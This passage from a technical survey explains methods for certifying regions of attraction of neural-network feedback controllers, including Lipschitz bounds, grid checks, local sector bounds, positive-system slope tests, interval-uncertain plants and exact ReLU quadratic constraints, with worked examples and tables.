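With V = |x|, every smaller disc around the target is an invariant sublevel set on which V falls at a fixed rate, so the right-hand side is the certified radius. For ρ = 0.6, b = 0.1, L = 1 and c = 0.1, this radius is 3. The table shows how the certified radius changes if the true L is 1 but the engineer uses a looser bound.

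| Bound used for L | Certified radius | Area with two states | Volume with four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 44% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The radius falls linearly as the bound increases, and the volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power of the number of states. In four dimensions, an overestimate of 50 per cent, about the gap between the norm product and the ECLipsE bound on the small digit classifier, would leave 48 per cent of the volume. The overestimates of 100 or more that occur in deeper networks would leave no certified region.

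The largest tolerable overestimate of L is a factor of (1 − ρ)/(bL), which is 4 here. A linear controller that contracts more strongly raises this limit; with ρ = 0.2 it would be 8. If the plant is linear, c is zero, and the proof covers every state when ρ + bL is below 1 and no states otherwise.

The formula is conservative because it assumes that all three terms push the state outward in the same direction. It also depends on the units of the state. The loop x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ is stable, but its matrix has norm 2.12, so the formula certifies nothing. If the second variable is 10x₂ instead of x₂, the norm drops to 0.61. This change of units replaces the discs with ellipses, which are the sublevel sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. A semidefinite program can search for a good P.

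### Computing the largest admissible constant

In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) look for a large L and a large region before training a network, such that every remainder with Lipschitz constant L is safe in that region. They then train a network to stay below L. Their plants run in continuous time and have parameters that can vary within known limits.

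The search starts with L = 0, a linear controller K and a safe domain shrunk to a point. Each step enlarges both L and the domain by a fixed amount. The solver dReal, which can prove inequalities about nonlinear functions, then bounds how far each slope of the plant deviates from the linear model on the new domain. With these bounds, a linear matrix inequality tests whether some V = xᵀPx falls for every admissible remainder and every parameter value. Solving for K and P together would be nonconvex because they multiply each other, so the algorithm adjusts K with P fixed and then P with K fixed. It stops when the inequality has no solution or after the planned number of steps.

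Their example has two states and two control inputs:

ẋ₁ = −(1 + ω₁)x₂ + u₁, ẋ₂ = x₁ + (1 + ω₂)(x₁² − 1)x₂ + u₂

Here ω₁ can vary by ±0.05 and ω₂ by ±0.1. Talukder and Kumar obtained L = 1.1 and the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 0.3272. Using the P they print, the ellipse has an area of 0.43, or 62 per cent of the five-sided safe domain. The true limit on L may be higher than 1.1, which they describe as the maximal Lipschitz bound, because their search raised L by 0.055 per step and stopped after its set 20 steps, while the inequality still held. The plant is also an easy one. With nominal parameters and no control, x₁² + x₂² never increases while |x₁| < 1, and the plant converges from the whole safe domain. The example therefore tests whether the network can do harm, but doesn't test the method on an unstable plant.

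The network had five tanh neurons and no biases. Talukder and Kumar bounded its Lipschitz constant by a product of row sums, which gave 0.8218. A closer calculation from their published weights puts the true constant in the same norm between 0.20 and 0.29, so the norm product was about three to four times too large. This did not affect the certified region, because 0.8218 was already below the limit of 1.1. In this design the region is the same for every network that meets the limit, so a loose bound restricts the training instead of shrinking the region.

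That restriction can become severe in a larger network. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) applied the method to a quadcopter with 12 states, four motors and a correction network of five hidden layers with 64 ReLUs each. The search gave a limit of L = 1.2613 on a box that allows 1.89 meters of position error and 0.25 radians of tilt. To bound the trained network's Lipschitz constant, Gu and Kumar switched to the Euclidean norm and a semidefinite program, which gave 3.15. They then multiplied the last layer by 0.4, which lowered the bound to 1.2608 and met the limit.

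The row-sum product gave a bound of 2,920. Gu and Kumar report a more than 2,400-fold improvement, although their two figures give a ratio of about 2,300. The figures are also in different norms, but with 12 inputs this can explain a factor of at most √12, or about 3.5. An engineer who relied on the norm product would have had to divide the last layer by more than 2,000, leaving the network with almost no effect. Even scaling by 0.4 removes 60 per cent of the size of every correction, though it preserves the direction, so the certified controller is not quite the one that reinforcement learning optimized.

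Some conservatism remains in the matrix inequality however L is computed, because the inequality uses the Lipschitz bound only to limit the slope of each control input with respect to each state variable to between −L and L. For 12 states and four inputs, a matrix whose entries all equal L satisfies these limits but has a Euclidean norm of 6.9L, so the proof must cover remainders almost seven times as strong as the Lipschitz bound permits.

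### Checking a grid of states

A Lipschitz constant can also be used in a different kind of proof, where a computer evaluates the controller at a grid of states and the constant bounds the change between them. Because this proof uses the controller's actual output at every grid point, it can handle an unstable plant and does not need a linear part K.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, lay a grid over the state space such that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. They measure distance in the 1-norm. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the controller, the plant and the Lyapunov function. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ has the following effects:

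- The control input changes by at most L_π τ, so the state and input together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
- The next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V(x⁺) by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
- V(x) changes by at most L_V τ.

The quantity V(x⁺) − V(x) can therefore rise by at most L_Δ τ between grid points, where

L_Δ = L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V

If V falls by more than L_Δ τ at every grid point in a sublevel set, it falls everywhere in that set. Berkenkamp and colleagues learn the plant from measurements, so they also subtract a statistical error band, and their guarantee holds only with high probability.

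The grid spacing determines how many points must be checked. In n dimensions, a grid with spacing s leaves the center of each cell at a distance ns/2 from the nearest grid points. Suppose L_Δ = 10 and V falls by a little more than 0.1 at every grid point, so τ can be 0.01. A box of side 2 then needs 200 points per side in two dimensions, or 40,000 in total. In six dimensions, it needs 600 per side, or about 47 quadrillion in total.

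Doubling L_Δ halves the permitted grid spacing and multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for a pendulum, 64 for six states and 4,096 for twelve. Overestimating L_π has less effect when L_π is small, because L_Δ also includes terms that do not depend on L_π. With L_V = L_f = 1, doubling L_π from 1 to 2 raises L_Δ from 3 to 4, but doubling it from 100 to 200 nearly doubles L_Δ. As long as the computer can handle the finer grid, a looser constant makes the computation longer without shrinking the certified region.

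The check fails near the target, where V can decrease only slightly. If each step reduces V = |x| by 0.4|x| and the margin L_Δ τ is 0.1, the check fails at every grid point with |x| below 0.25. Doubling L_Δ on the same grid raises this threshold to 0.5, and no finite grid reduces it to zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume a small safe set around the target, which an engineer can establish from a linear model.

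Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The experiment relaxed the theory by using error bands that held with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. They concede that the grid suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" and suggest refining it only where necessary.

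Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, do this for systems whose equations are unknown but whose Lipschitz constant is given. An earlier method needed 9 million evenly spaced samples for a two-state oscillator. Hsieh and colleagues add samples only where the proof has not yet succeeded, and can use a smaller Lipschitz constant for a region if one is available. They needed a few thousand samples for systems with two and three states, and in the best case less than 0.01 per cent of the earlier number. They, too, leave out a small ball around the target.

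Adaptive sampling delays the growth with dimension but does not remove it. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call sampling-based guarantees intractable for their ten-state quadrotor. They instead computed bounds that each hold over a whole box, and needed only 100 boxes. Training and certification together took 644 seconds. Their proof shows that nearby trajectories converge toward each other while they remain in the region, but not that they remain there, so the region is not yet a certified region of attraction.

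The grid method is still used for smaller systems. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) applies it to traction power supplies. The margin is an estimated constant, L_V(1 + L_f), times the largest distance from any state to its nearest mesh point. The check is a proof only if the estimate is a true upper bound. For continuous-time systems, the margin also depends on how quickly the gradient of V changes between states, which L_V does not bound.

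When V is also a neural network, an engineer can set L_V in advance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction and scales them to a chosen constant. A small L_V can help even without a grid, because it makes the contours of V rounder. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli raised the upper Lipschitz bound of a network inside their Lyapunov function from 1 to 16 on the pendulum, the certified area fell from 1,511 to 232. They used a single random seed and caution that too strict a bound can make training fail.

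### Local constants and their circularity

A global Lipschitz constant includes slopes that the controller has only at states far from the target. A local constant leaves these out, but computing it requires a region, and finding that region requires the constant.

The way out is to guess the region first. Take the earlier example with ρ = 0.6 and b = c = 0.1, and suppose that the local bound on a disc of radius ε is 0.5 + 0.5ε until it reaches the global bound of 4. The global bound certifies nothing. With the local one, the formula gives a radius of

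(1 − 0.6 − 0.1(0.5 + 0.5ε))/0.1 = 3.5 − 0.5ε

For ε = 1 this is 3, but the bound is valid only up to 1, so the certified radius is 1. For ε = 3 it is 2, so the certified radius is 2. The certified radius is largest when the two radii are equal, at ε = 2.33. A larger ε loosens the bound, and a smaller one leaves out part of the region where V is known to decrease.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) extends LipSDP to bound the Lipschitz constant over a box of inputs. As in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, pre-activation bounds for the box narrow each neuron's slope limits. On random tanh networks, the local bound started well below the global one and approached it as the box grew. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers, the local bound was 6.75 and the global one 14.38. The classifier provably tolerates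 an input change of 0.059 with the local bound and 0.028 with the global one.

For feedback loops, Hashemi and colleagues put the constraints on the neurons directly into the stability condition instead of using a Lipschitz constant. The semidefinite program then solves for P and the neurons' multipliers together. This keeps information about the direction of the control input, so the method can handle an unstable plant without a separate K.

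Their example shows this for a plant whose state grows by a factor of at least 1.2 per step in the long run if nobody controls it:

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs on 6,284 states to imitate model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead and applies the first planned input. To avoid the circularity, they fixed a square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ ε, computed the pre-activation bounds on it, and solved the program for a P such that V = xᵀPx does not increase anywhere in the square. They repeated this with different values of ε to find the largest one for which they could find such a P, then took the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the square.

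The largest ε was 0.669. The control law that the network imitates keeps |u| ≤ 1, so it cannot bring back any state with |x₂| above 2.5, where 0.2|x₂| exceeds 0.5. The certified ellipse reaches at most about a quarter of the way to that limit. Hashemi and colleagues did not compute the true region of attraction, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the method and how much to the controller. Their condition, V(x⁺) ≤ V(x), proves only that trajectories stay in the ellipse. Proving convergence would require V to decrease strictly. The same program can test this by replacing V(x) with, say, 0.99V(x), though the certified ellipse may be smaller.

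Part of the conservatism comes from constraining the undecided neurons for every pair of states in the square. The stability condition compares each state only with the target, so a sector bound for each neuron, centered on its value at the target, would be enough.

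## Local sector bounds computed neuron by neuron

Yin and colleagues base their stability theorem on sectors of this kind. Like Hashemi and colleagues, they include the neuron constraints directly in the stability condition, so the method can also handle unstable plants.

### From the weights to the sectors

The method starts by separating the linear parts of the network from the activation functions. Let v be the list of the inputs to all activation functions, layer after layer, and w the list of their outputs. For two layers of 32 neurons, each list has 64 entries. A single matrix N, filled with the weights and biases, gives the control input and all of v:

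[u; v] = N [x; w; 1], with w = φ(v)

Here φ applies the activation function to every entry, and everything else is linear. A forward pass at the target x* gives the equilibrium values v* and w*. Δ marks a deviation from equilibrium, so Δx = x − x* and Δv = v − v*. The biases cancel in the deviations, as they did in LipSDP, but they still affect the proof because v* depends on them.

Next, the engineer assumes that the input to every first-layer neuron stays within δ of its equilibrium value. For a neuron with weight row Wᵢ, this confines the state's deviation from equilibrium, Δx, to the strip |WᵢΔx| ≤ δ. With two state variables, the strips of all first-layer neurons overlap in a polygon around the equilibrium. The neurons with the largest weights have the narrowest strips, so they set most of the polygon's edges.

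Interval arithmetic extends the assumption to the deeper layers, using the centers Wc + b and half-widths |W|r given earlier. Tanh and ReLU never decrease, so each maps the ends of a neuron's input interval to the ends of its output interval.

This calculation ignores that all neurons of a layer depend on the same state. For example, if two first-layer neurons both compute tanh(x) and a second-layer neuron receives their difference, its true input is always zero. For |x| ≤ 1, however, interval arithmetic gives the input range [−1.52, 1.52], so the sector bound for tanh is only [0.60, 1]. Tighter linear relaxations track such dependencies but require more computation.

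The sector of a neuron then follows from the lines that join its equilibrium point to the other points of the graph over the interval. The flattest line gives the lower slope α and the steepest gives the upper slope β. For tanh on an interval [l, h], Yin and colleagues set β = 1 and

α = min{(tanh h − tanh v*)/(h − v*), (tanh v* − tanh l)/(v* − l)}

They add that β can be smaller. For tanh with v* = 1 and the interval [0.5, 1.5], the formula gives [0.29, 1], but the tightest sector is [0.29, 0.60]. This matters for networks with biases. The slope of tanh at 1 is 0.42, so a sector with β = 1 stays loose even in a tiny box.

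### The two matrix conditions

The certified region is an ellipsoid around the target, the set of states with V(x) = ΔxᵀPΔx ≤ 1. The unknowns are the matrix P and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron. The first condition is

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero, including pairs that the network could never produce. As long as every neuron stays in its sector, the sum is at least zero, so V(x⁺) − V(x) must be negative. For a linear plant, the left-hand side is quadratic in Δx and Δw, which makes the condition a linear matrix inequality. It has one row for each state variable and each neuron, or 66 rows for a pendulum with 64 neurons.

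A loop with a single neuron shows what the multipliers do. Take the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u from earlier with the controller u = −tanh(x), and assume |x| ≤ 1.9, where tanh lies in the sector [0.5, 1]. With V = x² and w = tanh(x), the condition becomes

(1.1x − w)² − x² + λ(w − 0.5x)(x − w) < 0

If λ = 0, the sector constraint drops out, and a large w violates the inequality. If λ = 20, the inequality fails inside the sector, for example at w = 0.75x, because the added term exceeds the decrease in V. If λ = 1.47, the xw terms cancel, and the left-hand side is about −0.52x² − 0.47w², which is negative except at x = w = 0. In a larger network, the solver has to find suitable multipliers for all neurons together with P.

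The sectors hold only inside the assumed box, so the second condition makes the ellipsoid fit into it. On the ellipsoid, |WᵢΔx| is at most the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. The condition is therefore

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ² for every first-layer neuron i

which is equivalent to a small linear matrix inequality in P for each of these neurons.

Together, the two conditions guarantee that a state in the ellipsoid stays there. If the state is in the ellipsoid, the first-layer inputs are in the box, the deeper inputs are in their intervals, and every sector bound holds. V then decreases, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. As with local Lipschitz constants, the engineer has to guess a region first, but here the program that finds the ellipsoid also checks the guess.

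The first condition constrains only the shape of the ellipsoid, since it still holds when P and all the λᵢ are multiplied by the same positive number. The second condition limits the size. Among the ellipsoids that satisfy both, Yin and colleagues choose the one whose matrix P has the smallest trace. They use the trace as a proxy for volume because maximizing the volume directly would make the problem nonconvex.

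### Choosing the size of the box

A larger δ leaves more room for the ellipsoid but widens the sectors. Any ellipsoid shape that works with wide sectors also works with narrower ones, so the set of usable shapes can only shrink as δ grows.

With one state variable, the only possible shape is an interval, and a larger box is better until the program fails. In the loop above, it fails when the lower slope tanh(δ)/δ drops to 0.1, at δ = 10. The true region of attraction also ends there, because at x = 10 the control input is almost exactly −1 and cancels the growth of the plant, so the state does not move. Local sectors therefore recover practically the whole region of attraction, although the global sector [0, 1] cannot certify any of it.

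With several state variables, the shapes that remain near the limit may be long and thin, so a smaller box can give a larger ellipsoid. No formula gives the best δ. Yin and colleagues suggest a grid search that uses the same δ for all first-layer neurons and solves one semidefinite program for each value.

### ReLU sectors

The ReLU has only two slopes, so its sectors follow from v* and the interval [l, h]. If l ≥ 0 or h ≤ 0, the neuron cannot switch and is exactly linear, with Δw = Δv or Δw = 0 respectively.

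If v* is positive and l is negative, the flattest line runs from the equilibrium point (v*, v*) to the far end of the flat part, (l, 0). The sector is

[v*/(v* − l), 1]

If v* is negative and h is positive, the steepest line runs from (v*, 0) to (h, h), and the sector is

[0, h/(h − v*)]

The table compares these sectors with those of tanh when the input can move by the same distance in both directions.

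| Distance from v* | tanh, v* = 0 | ReLU, v* = 0 | ReLU, v* = 1 | ReLU, v* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.92, 1] | [0, 1] | exactly 1 | exactly 0 |
| 2 | [0.48, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| 5 | [0.20, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.2, 1] | [0, 0.8] |

As the box around the equilibrium grows, the sector for a tanh loosens gradually, while a ReLU with a nonzero equilibrium input stays exactly linear until the box reaches its switching point. If the box is too small for any ReLU to switch, the controller is affine and the first condition becomes the standard stability test for a linear loop.

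The column for v* = 0 applies to every neuron of a ReLU controller without biases whose target is at zero. Its sectors do not depend on δ, so shrinking the box does not tighten them. A deeper neuron whose incoming weights all have the same sign never switches, whatever the size of the box. If the plant is linear, there is also no local region to find, because all states converge if all states near the target do. Since ReLU(sv) = s ReLU(v) for any positive s, scaling the state by s scales the control input and the next state by s. Every trajectory is therefore a scaled copy of one that starts near the target.

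Sectors [0, 1] cannot prove stability if the plant is unstable, because they allow Δw = 0 for every neuron at once, which makes the control input zero. They therefore fail to certify the controller u = −0.5x, written with two ReLUs, although the loop converges from every starting state. LipSDP fails on this controller for the same reason. Constraints that describe each ReLU exactly can remove this obstacle, because they exclude a zero output for a positive input.

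Tanh controllers without biases do not have this problem, because the lower slope is positive on every bounded interval.

### The pendulum and the vehicle

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two tanh controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 neurons. The first balances a 0.15 kg, 0.5 m pendulum upright with a torque of at most 0.7 N m.

The pendulum's nonlinear equation splits into a linear model and a correction, θ − sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. If θ stays within 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, the correction lies in the sector [0, 0.087]. The torque limit also has a sector, whose lower slope is 0.7 divided by the largest torque the network can command inside the box. A second version of the theorem combines all these sectors, and the proof includes a check that the ellipse stays within 42 degrees.

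With δ = 0.1, tanh lies in the sector [0.997, 1] in the first layer, so this layer is almost linear. The solver found an ellipse for this box, which Yin and colleagues plot against simulated trajectories, but they do not report its area. Some of the conservatism comes from the bound on the correction term, not from the network. This bound excludes angles beyond 42 degrees, although the maximum torque can hold the pendulum still at up to about 72 degrees.

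The second controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 meters per second, about 100 km/h. The four state variables are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The proof also covers a steering actuator that deviates from its command by up to 10 per cent.

Here Yin and colleagues added a constraint that links successive time steps. A sector treats every step separately, so a neuron could receive the same input twice and respond with the lower slope the first time and the upper slope the second. A fixed activation function cannot do that. Suppose its slope lies between m and 1 on the neuron's interval, and write q(k) = v(k) − w(k) at step k, with the target at zero. The off-by-one constraint is

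Σ (w(k) − m v(k)) (q(k) − q(k − 1)) ≥ 0

where the sum runs from the first step to any later one, and q is zero before the first step. Single terms can be negative, but the running total cannot. The reason is that w − mv never decreases as q increases. Each term is therefore at least as large as the change, from one step to the next, in the area under the graph of w − mv against q. This area starts at zero and is never negative.

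| Vehicle example | Sectors only | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of P⁻¹ at δ = 0.6 | 320,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Largest δ for which the program has a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues write, so the 3.4-fold increase in the determinant corresponds to a region about 1.85 times as large. The largest workable box more than doubled in width, and the lower slope allowed by the proof in the first layer fell from 0.87 to 0.63.

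The constraint makes the program larger because it needs the previous value of q for every neuron, which adds 64 variables to the Lyapunov function. Not counting any variables for the actuator, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix with 10 free entries to a 68 × 68 matrix with 2,346. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since derived constraints for ReLU networks that also link time steps.

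Another weakness of sector bounds is that they are loose where tanh saturates. The sector [0.20, 1], which holds for inputs up to 5, allows any output from 0.5 to 2.5 at an input of 2.5, although tanh never exceeds 1. *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) replaces the quadratic inequalities with polynomial ones that can follow the curve more closely, and tests them on two systems for which sectors give conservative regions of attraction. The proofs use sum-of-squares programming, which reduces polynomial inequalities to semidefinite programs. These programs tend to grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials.

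### Positive systems without a semidefinite program

In some plants, such as a network of tanks or a biological population, no state variable can become negative. A system is positive if every trajectory that starts with nonnegative entries keeps them nonnegative. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) uses this property to replace the semidefinite program with two checks on small matrices.

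They treat the whole network as a single function of a measured output y = Cx and look for slopes γ₁ and γ₂ such that

γ₁y ≤ π(y) ≤ γ₂y for all y between 0 and a limit ȳ

The calculation propagates bounds through the layers as in interval arithmetic, but the bounds are multiples of y instead of fixed numbers. Suppose the outputs of a layer lie between ℓy and uy. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights of the next layer and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Because the networks have no biases, the next layer's pre-activations lie between (W⁺ℓ + W⁻u)y and (W⁺u + W⁻ℓ)y. The activation functions then multiply the slopes of these bounds by factors that depend on the pre-activation bounds.

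For a plant ẋ = Ax + Bu in which B and C have no negative entries, the checks are that A + Bγ₁C has no negative off-diagonal entries, which keeps the state from becoming negative, and that the linear system with matrix A + Bγ₂C is stable. For positive systems, stability at the extreme slopes of a sector guarantees stability for every function in between, which is not true of systems in general.

Their example is an unstable plant with two state variables and y = x₁ + x₂, controlled by a network that imitates a conventional controller. The checks allow slopes from −3 to −1.276, and the network's bounds stay in this range up to ȳ = 12.2. Because a trajectory can rise before it falls, the starting states must satisfy the stricter limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12. The table compares this result with the method of Yin and colleagues and with a variant that uses a quadratic Lyapunov function.

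| Method | Time | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes passed through the layers | 0.0005 s | Triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12 |
| Matrix inequalities of Yin and colleagues | 1.03 s | Ellipse |
| Quadratic V, checked at sampled points | 5.45 s | Larger ellipse, not proved |

The first method ran about 2,000 times faster than the matrix inequalities, and Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report that it also gave the larger region. But the two shapes are hard to compare, because the proof for the triangle covers only states without negative entries, where the triangle's area is 13, while the ellipse surrounds the target and includes states with negative entries. The triangle could also be larger with no tradeoff, since the underlying Lyapunov function is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ whose largest sublevel set with y ≤ 12.2 has an area of about 31.

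The quadratic variant enlarges an ellipse as long as V falls at sampled points on its boundary. The resulting region has an area of about 84 among the non-negative states. V could still rise between samples, so the region is an estimate, not a certificate. Adding a Lipschitz margin, as in the grid method, could make it a certificate.

Many plants, including the upright pendulum, do not qualify for the fast method. To stabilize the pendulum, the controller must push back harder than gravity pulls. This makes an off-diagonal entry negative, so no controller can pass both checks.

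### Plants that are not known exactly

Engineers rarely know the matrices A and B exactly. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, extend the theorem of Yin and colleagues to plants where only a lower and an upper limit are known for each entry of A and B. They rewrite the first condition so that A and B enter linearly. Every possible plant is a weighted average of the corner plants, in which each entry is at one of its limits, so it is enough to find one P and one set of multipliers that work for all corner plants. With n state variables and m control inputs, there are up to 2^(n(n + m)) corner plants, which is 64 for a pendulum and about 8 × 10²⁸ for a plant with eight state variables and four inputs.

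To avoid listing the corners, Zhang and Xu also derive three relaxed conditions that bound the effect of all uncertain entries together. They prove that the three are equivalent, so an engineer can use whichever is fastest. Their test system was a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, with a tolerance of 5 per cent on every coefficient.

| Carts | State variables | Neurons | Time, all corners | Time, fastest relaxed condition | Volume, all corners | Volume, relaxed |
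|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2.2 s | 0.14 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 32 | 673 s | 0.17 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | over 3 hours | 0.32 s | not finished | 22,473 |

The relaxation reduced the volume by less than one per cent wherever both programs finished. Zhang and Xu also reused the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues on a linearized pendulum whose length was known to within a centimeter. Using all corners gave an area of 1.561 in 3.0 seconds, and the relaxed conditions gave 1.560 in 0.5 seconds. For networks of this size, an uncertain plant therefore adds little to the computing time.

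Positive systems need even less computation, because two extreme matrices represent the whole range of plants. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, extend the slope method to such plants and to delays of any length. Their checks took about 0.00005 seconds, while their own adaptation of the matrix inequalities took 2.22 seconds in one of two settings and found no certificate in the other. Part of the difference arises because the matrix inequalities need extra variables for every time step of delay. The extended slope method proves local stability but does not calculate a region of attraction.

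Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, give a formula for the largest change in the plant matrix that a positive loop tolerates. They use a cruder global sector, computed by replacing every weight with its absolute value and multiplying the weight matrices. In their example, the sector is [−0.91, 0.91] and the formula gives a tolerance of 2.04, but simulations became unstable only at 3.15. They attribute the gap to the loose sector. However, with the matrices as printed, the loop passes the stability check only for slopes up to 0.71, so the 2.04 tolerance does not follow from them.

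Network size remains the main limit on the neuron-by-neuron approach, because every neuron adds a row to the matrix. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* reduces the final stability condition to a matrix inequality whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers, not the depth. It allows for uncertain plants and keeps more information about the network than a single gain does. But its conditions compare any two trajectories and hold globally, so they cannot use the tighter sectors near a target or give a region of attraction.

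The original procedure is still used for small networks. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) applies it to processes such as heat spreading through a material, where the controller acts only at the edge.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, argue that bounding a known function with quadratic constraints is inherently conservative. They use such constraints only for the unknown part of the plant, and check the network and the known dynamics directly with alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with case splitting. Their certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from matrix inequalities that bound every nonlinearity. Their method also trains the controller and the Lyapunov-like function to enlarge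 the region, so the looseness of the sector bounds may not explain the whole difference.

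## Exact ReLU models as quadratic constraints

Sector bounds cannot certify a bias-free ReLU controller on an unstable plant. A fuller description of the ReLU removes this limitation, and much of that description can be included in the same kind of matrix inequality.

### From the sector to the exact ReLU

A number w equals max(0, v) if and only if

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0

The complementarity condition, w(w − v) = 0, leaves two candidates, w = 0 and w = v, and the inequalities w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v select the larger one. The sector [0, 1] constraint, w(v − w) ≥ 0, is weaker because it only requires w to lie between 0 and v. It allows every output from 0 to 2 when v = 2 and every output from −2 to 0 when v = −2, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

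The equation can replace the sector inequality in the stability condition. Each neuron's multiplier can then have either sign, because the term it multiplies is always zero. But this alone does not help with an unstable plant, because setting w = 0 for every neuron satisfies the equation and gives the zero controller again. The inequality w ≥ v would exclude this solution, but it is linear, and the stability condition has only terms of degree two. These terms stay the same when v and w both change sign, so they cannot distinguish w ≥ v from w ≤ v.

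### Products across neurons

Multiplying the inequalities of two neurons i and j gives constraints of the right degree:

wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0, wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0

Take the controller u = −0.5x, written with two ReLUs as u = w₁ − w₂, where v₁ = −0.5x and v₂ = 0.5x. LipSDP and sector bounds both failed on it. If both ReLUs were off, the second product would be −0.25x², which is negative. If both were on, the first product would be −0.25x². The constraints therefore exclude both cases, and a short calculation shows that they determine u completely:

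(u + 0.5x)² = w₁(w₁ − v₁) + w₂(w₂ − v₂) − w₁w₂ − (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂)

The first two terms on the right are zero, and the other two are at most zero. The square on the left can't be negative, so it must be zero, which gives u = −0.5x.

In the loop x⁺ = 1.1x + u with V = x², a multiplier of 2 on these constraints turns the left-hand side of the stability condition into

(1.1x + u)² − x² − 2(u + 0.5x)²

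This is at most −0.28x² for every u, which proves convergence from every starting state.

### Copositive multipliers

For n ReLUs, let z be the vector of differences wᵢ − vᵢ followed by the outputs wᵢ. Its 2n entries are never negative. Any weighted sum of the products above has the form zᵀNz, where N has no negative entries. More generally, zᵀQz ≥ 0 is a valid constraint for every copositive matrix Q, meaning one whose quadratic form is nonnegative on all nonnegative vectors. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) introduced these matrices as multipliers in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, so that the solver searches for Q together with P.

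The hard part is ensuring that Q is copositive. A computer can quickly check whether a matrix is positive semidefinite by computing its eigenvalues. To check copositivity, it has to minimize a quadratic form over nonnegative vectors, and any subset of the entries may be zero at the minimum. This problem is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Ebihara and colleagues therefore restrict the search to matrices of the form Q = S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search over all of them. Every copositive matrix with at most four rows can be written this way, but some with five or more cannot. Since Q has 2n rows for n ReLUs, the restriction excludes no copositive matrices when there are one or two ReLUs. With three or more, it can make the test fail on a stable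 loop, even though the ReLU model is exact.

In their experiment, Ebihara and colleagues varied two weights of a recurrent network with six ReLUs. When they added copositive multipliers to a test based on slopes and sectors, the test certified more combinations of the two weights. The gain is visible in the plots, but the paper doesn't give the areas of the certified regions. Larger semidefinite programs can approximate copositivity as closely as desired, but the researchers judge that these programs grow too fast for networks of realistic size.

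### The complete set of constraints

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterize every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. For each activation pattern, let D be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each ReLU that is on and −1 for each one that is off, and let a be the list of absolute values of the entries of v. Then

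v = Da and w = ½(I + D)a

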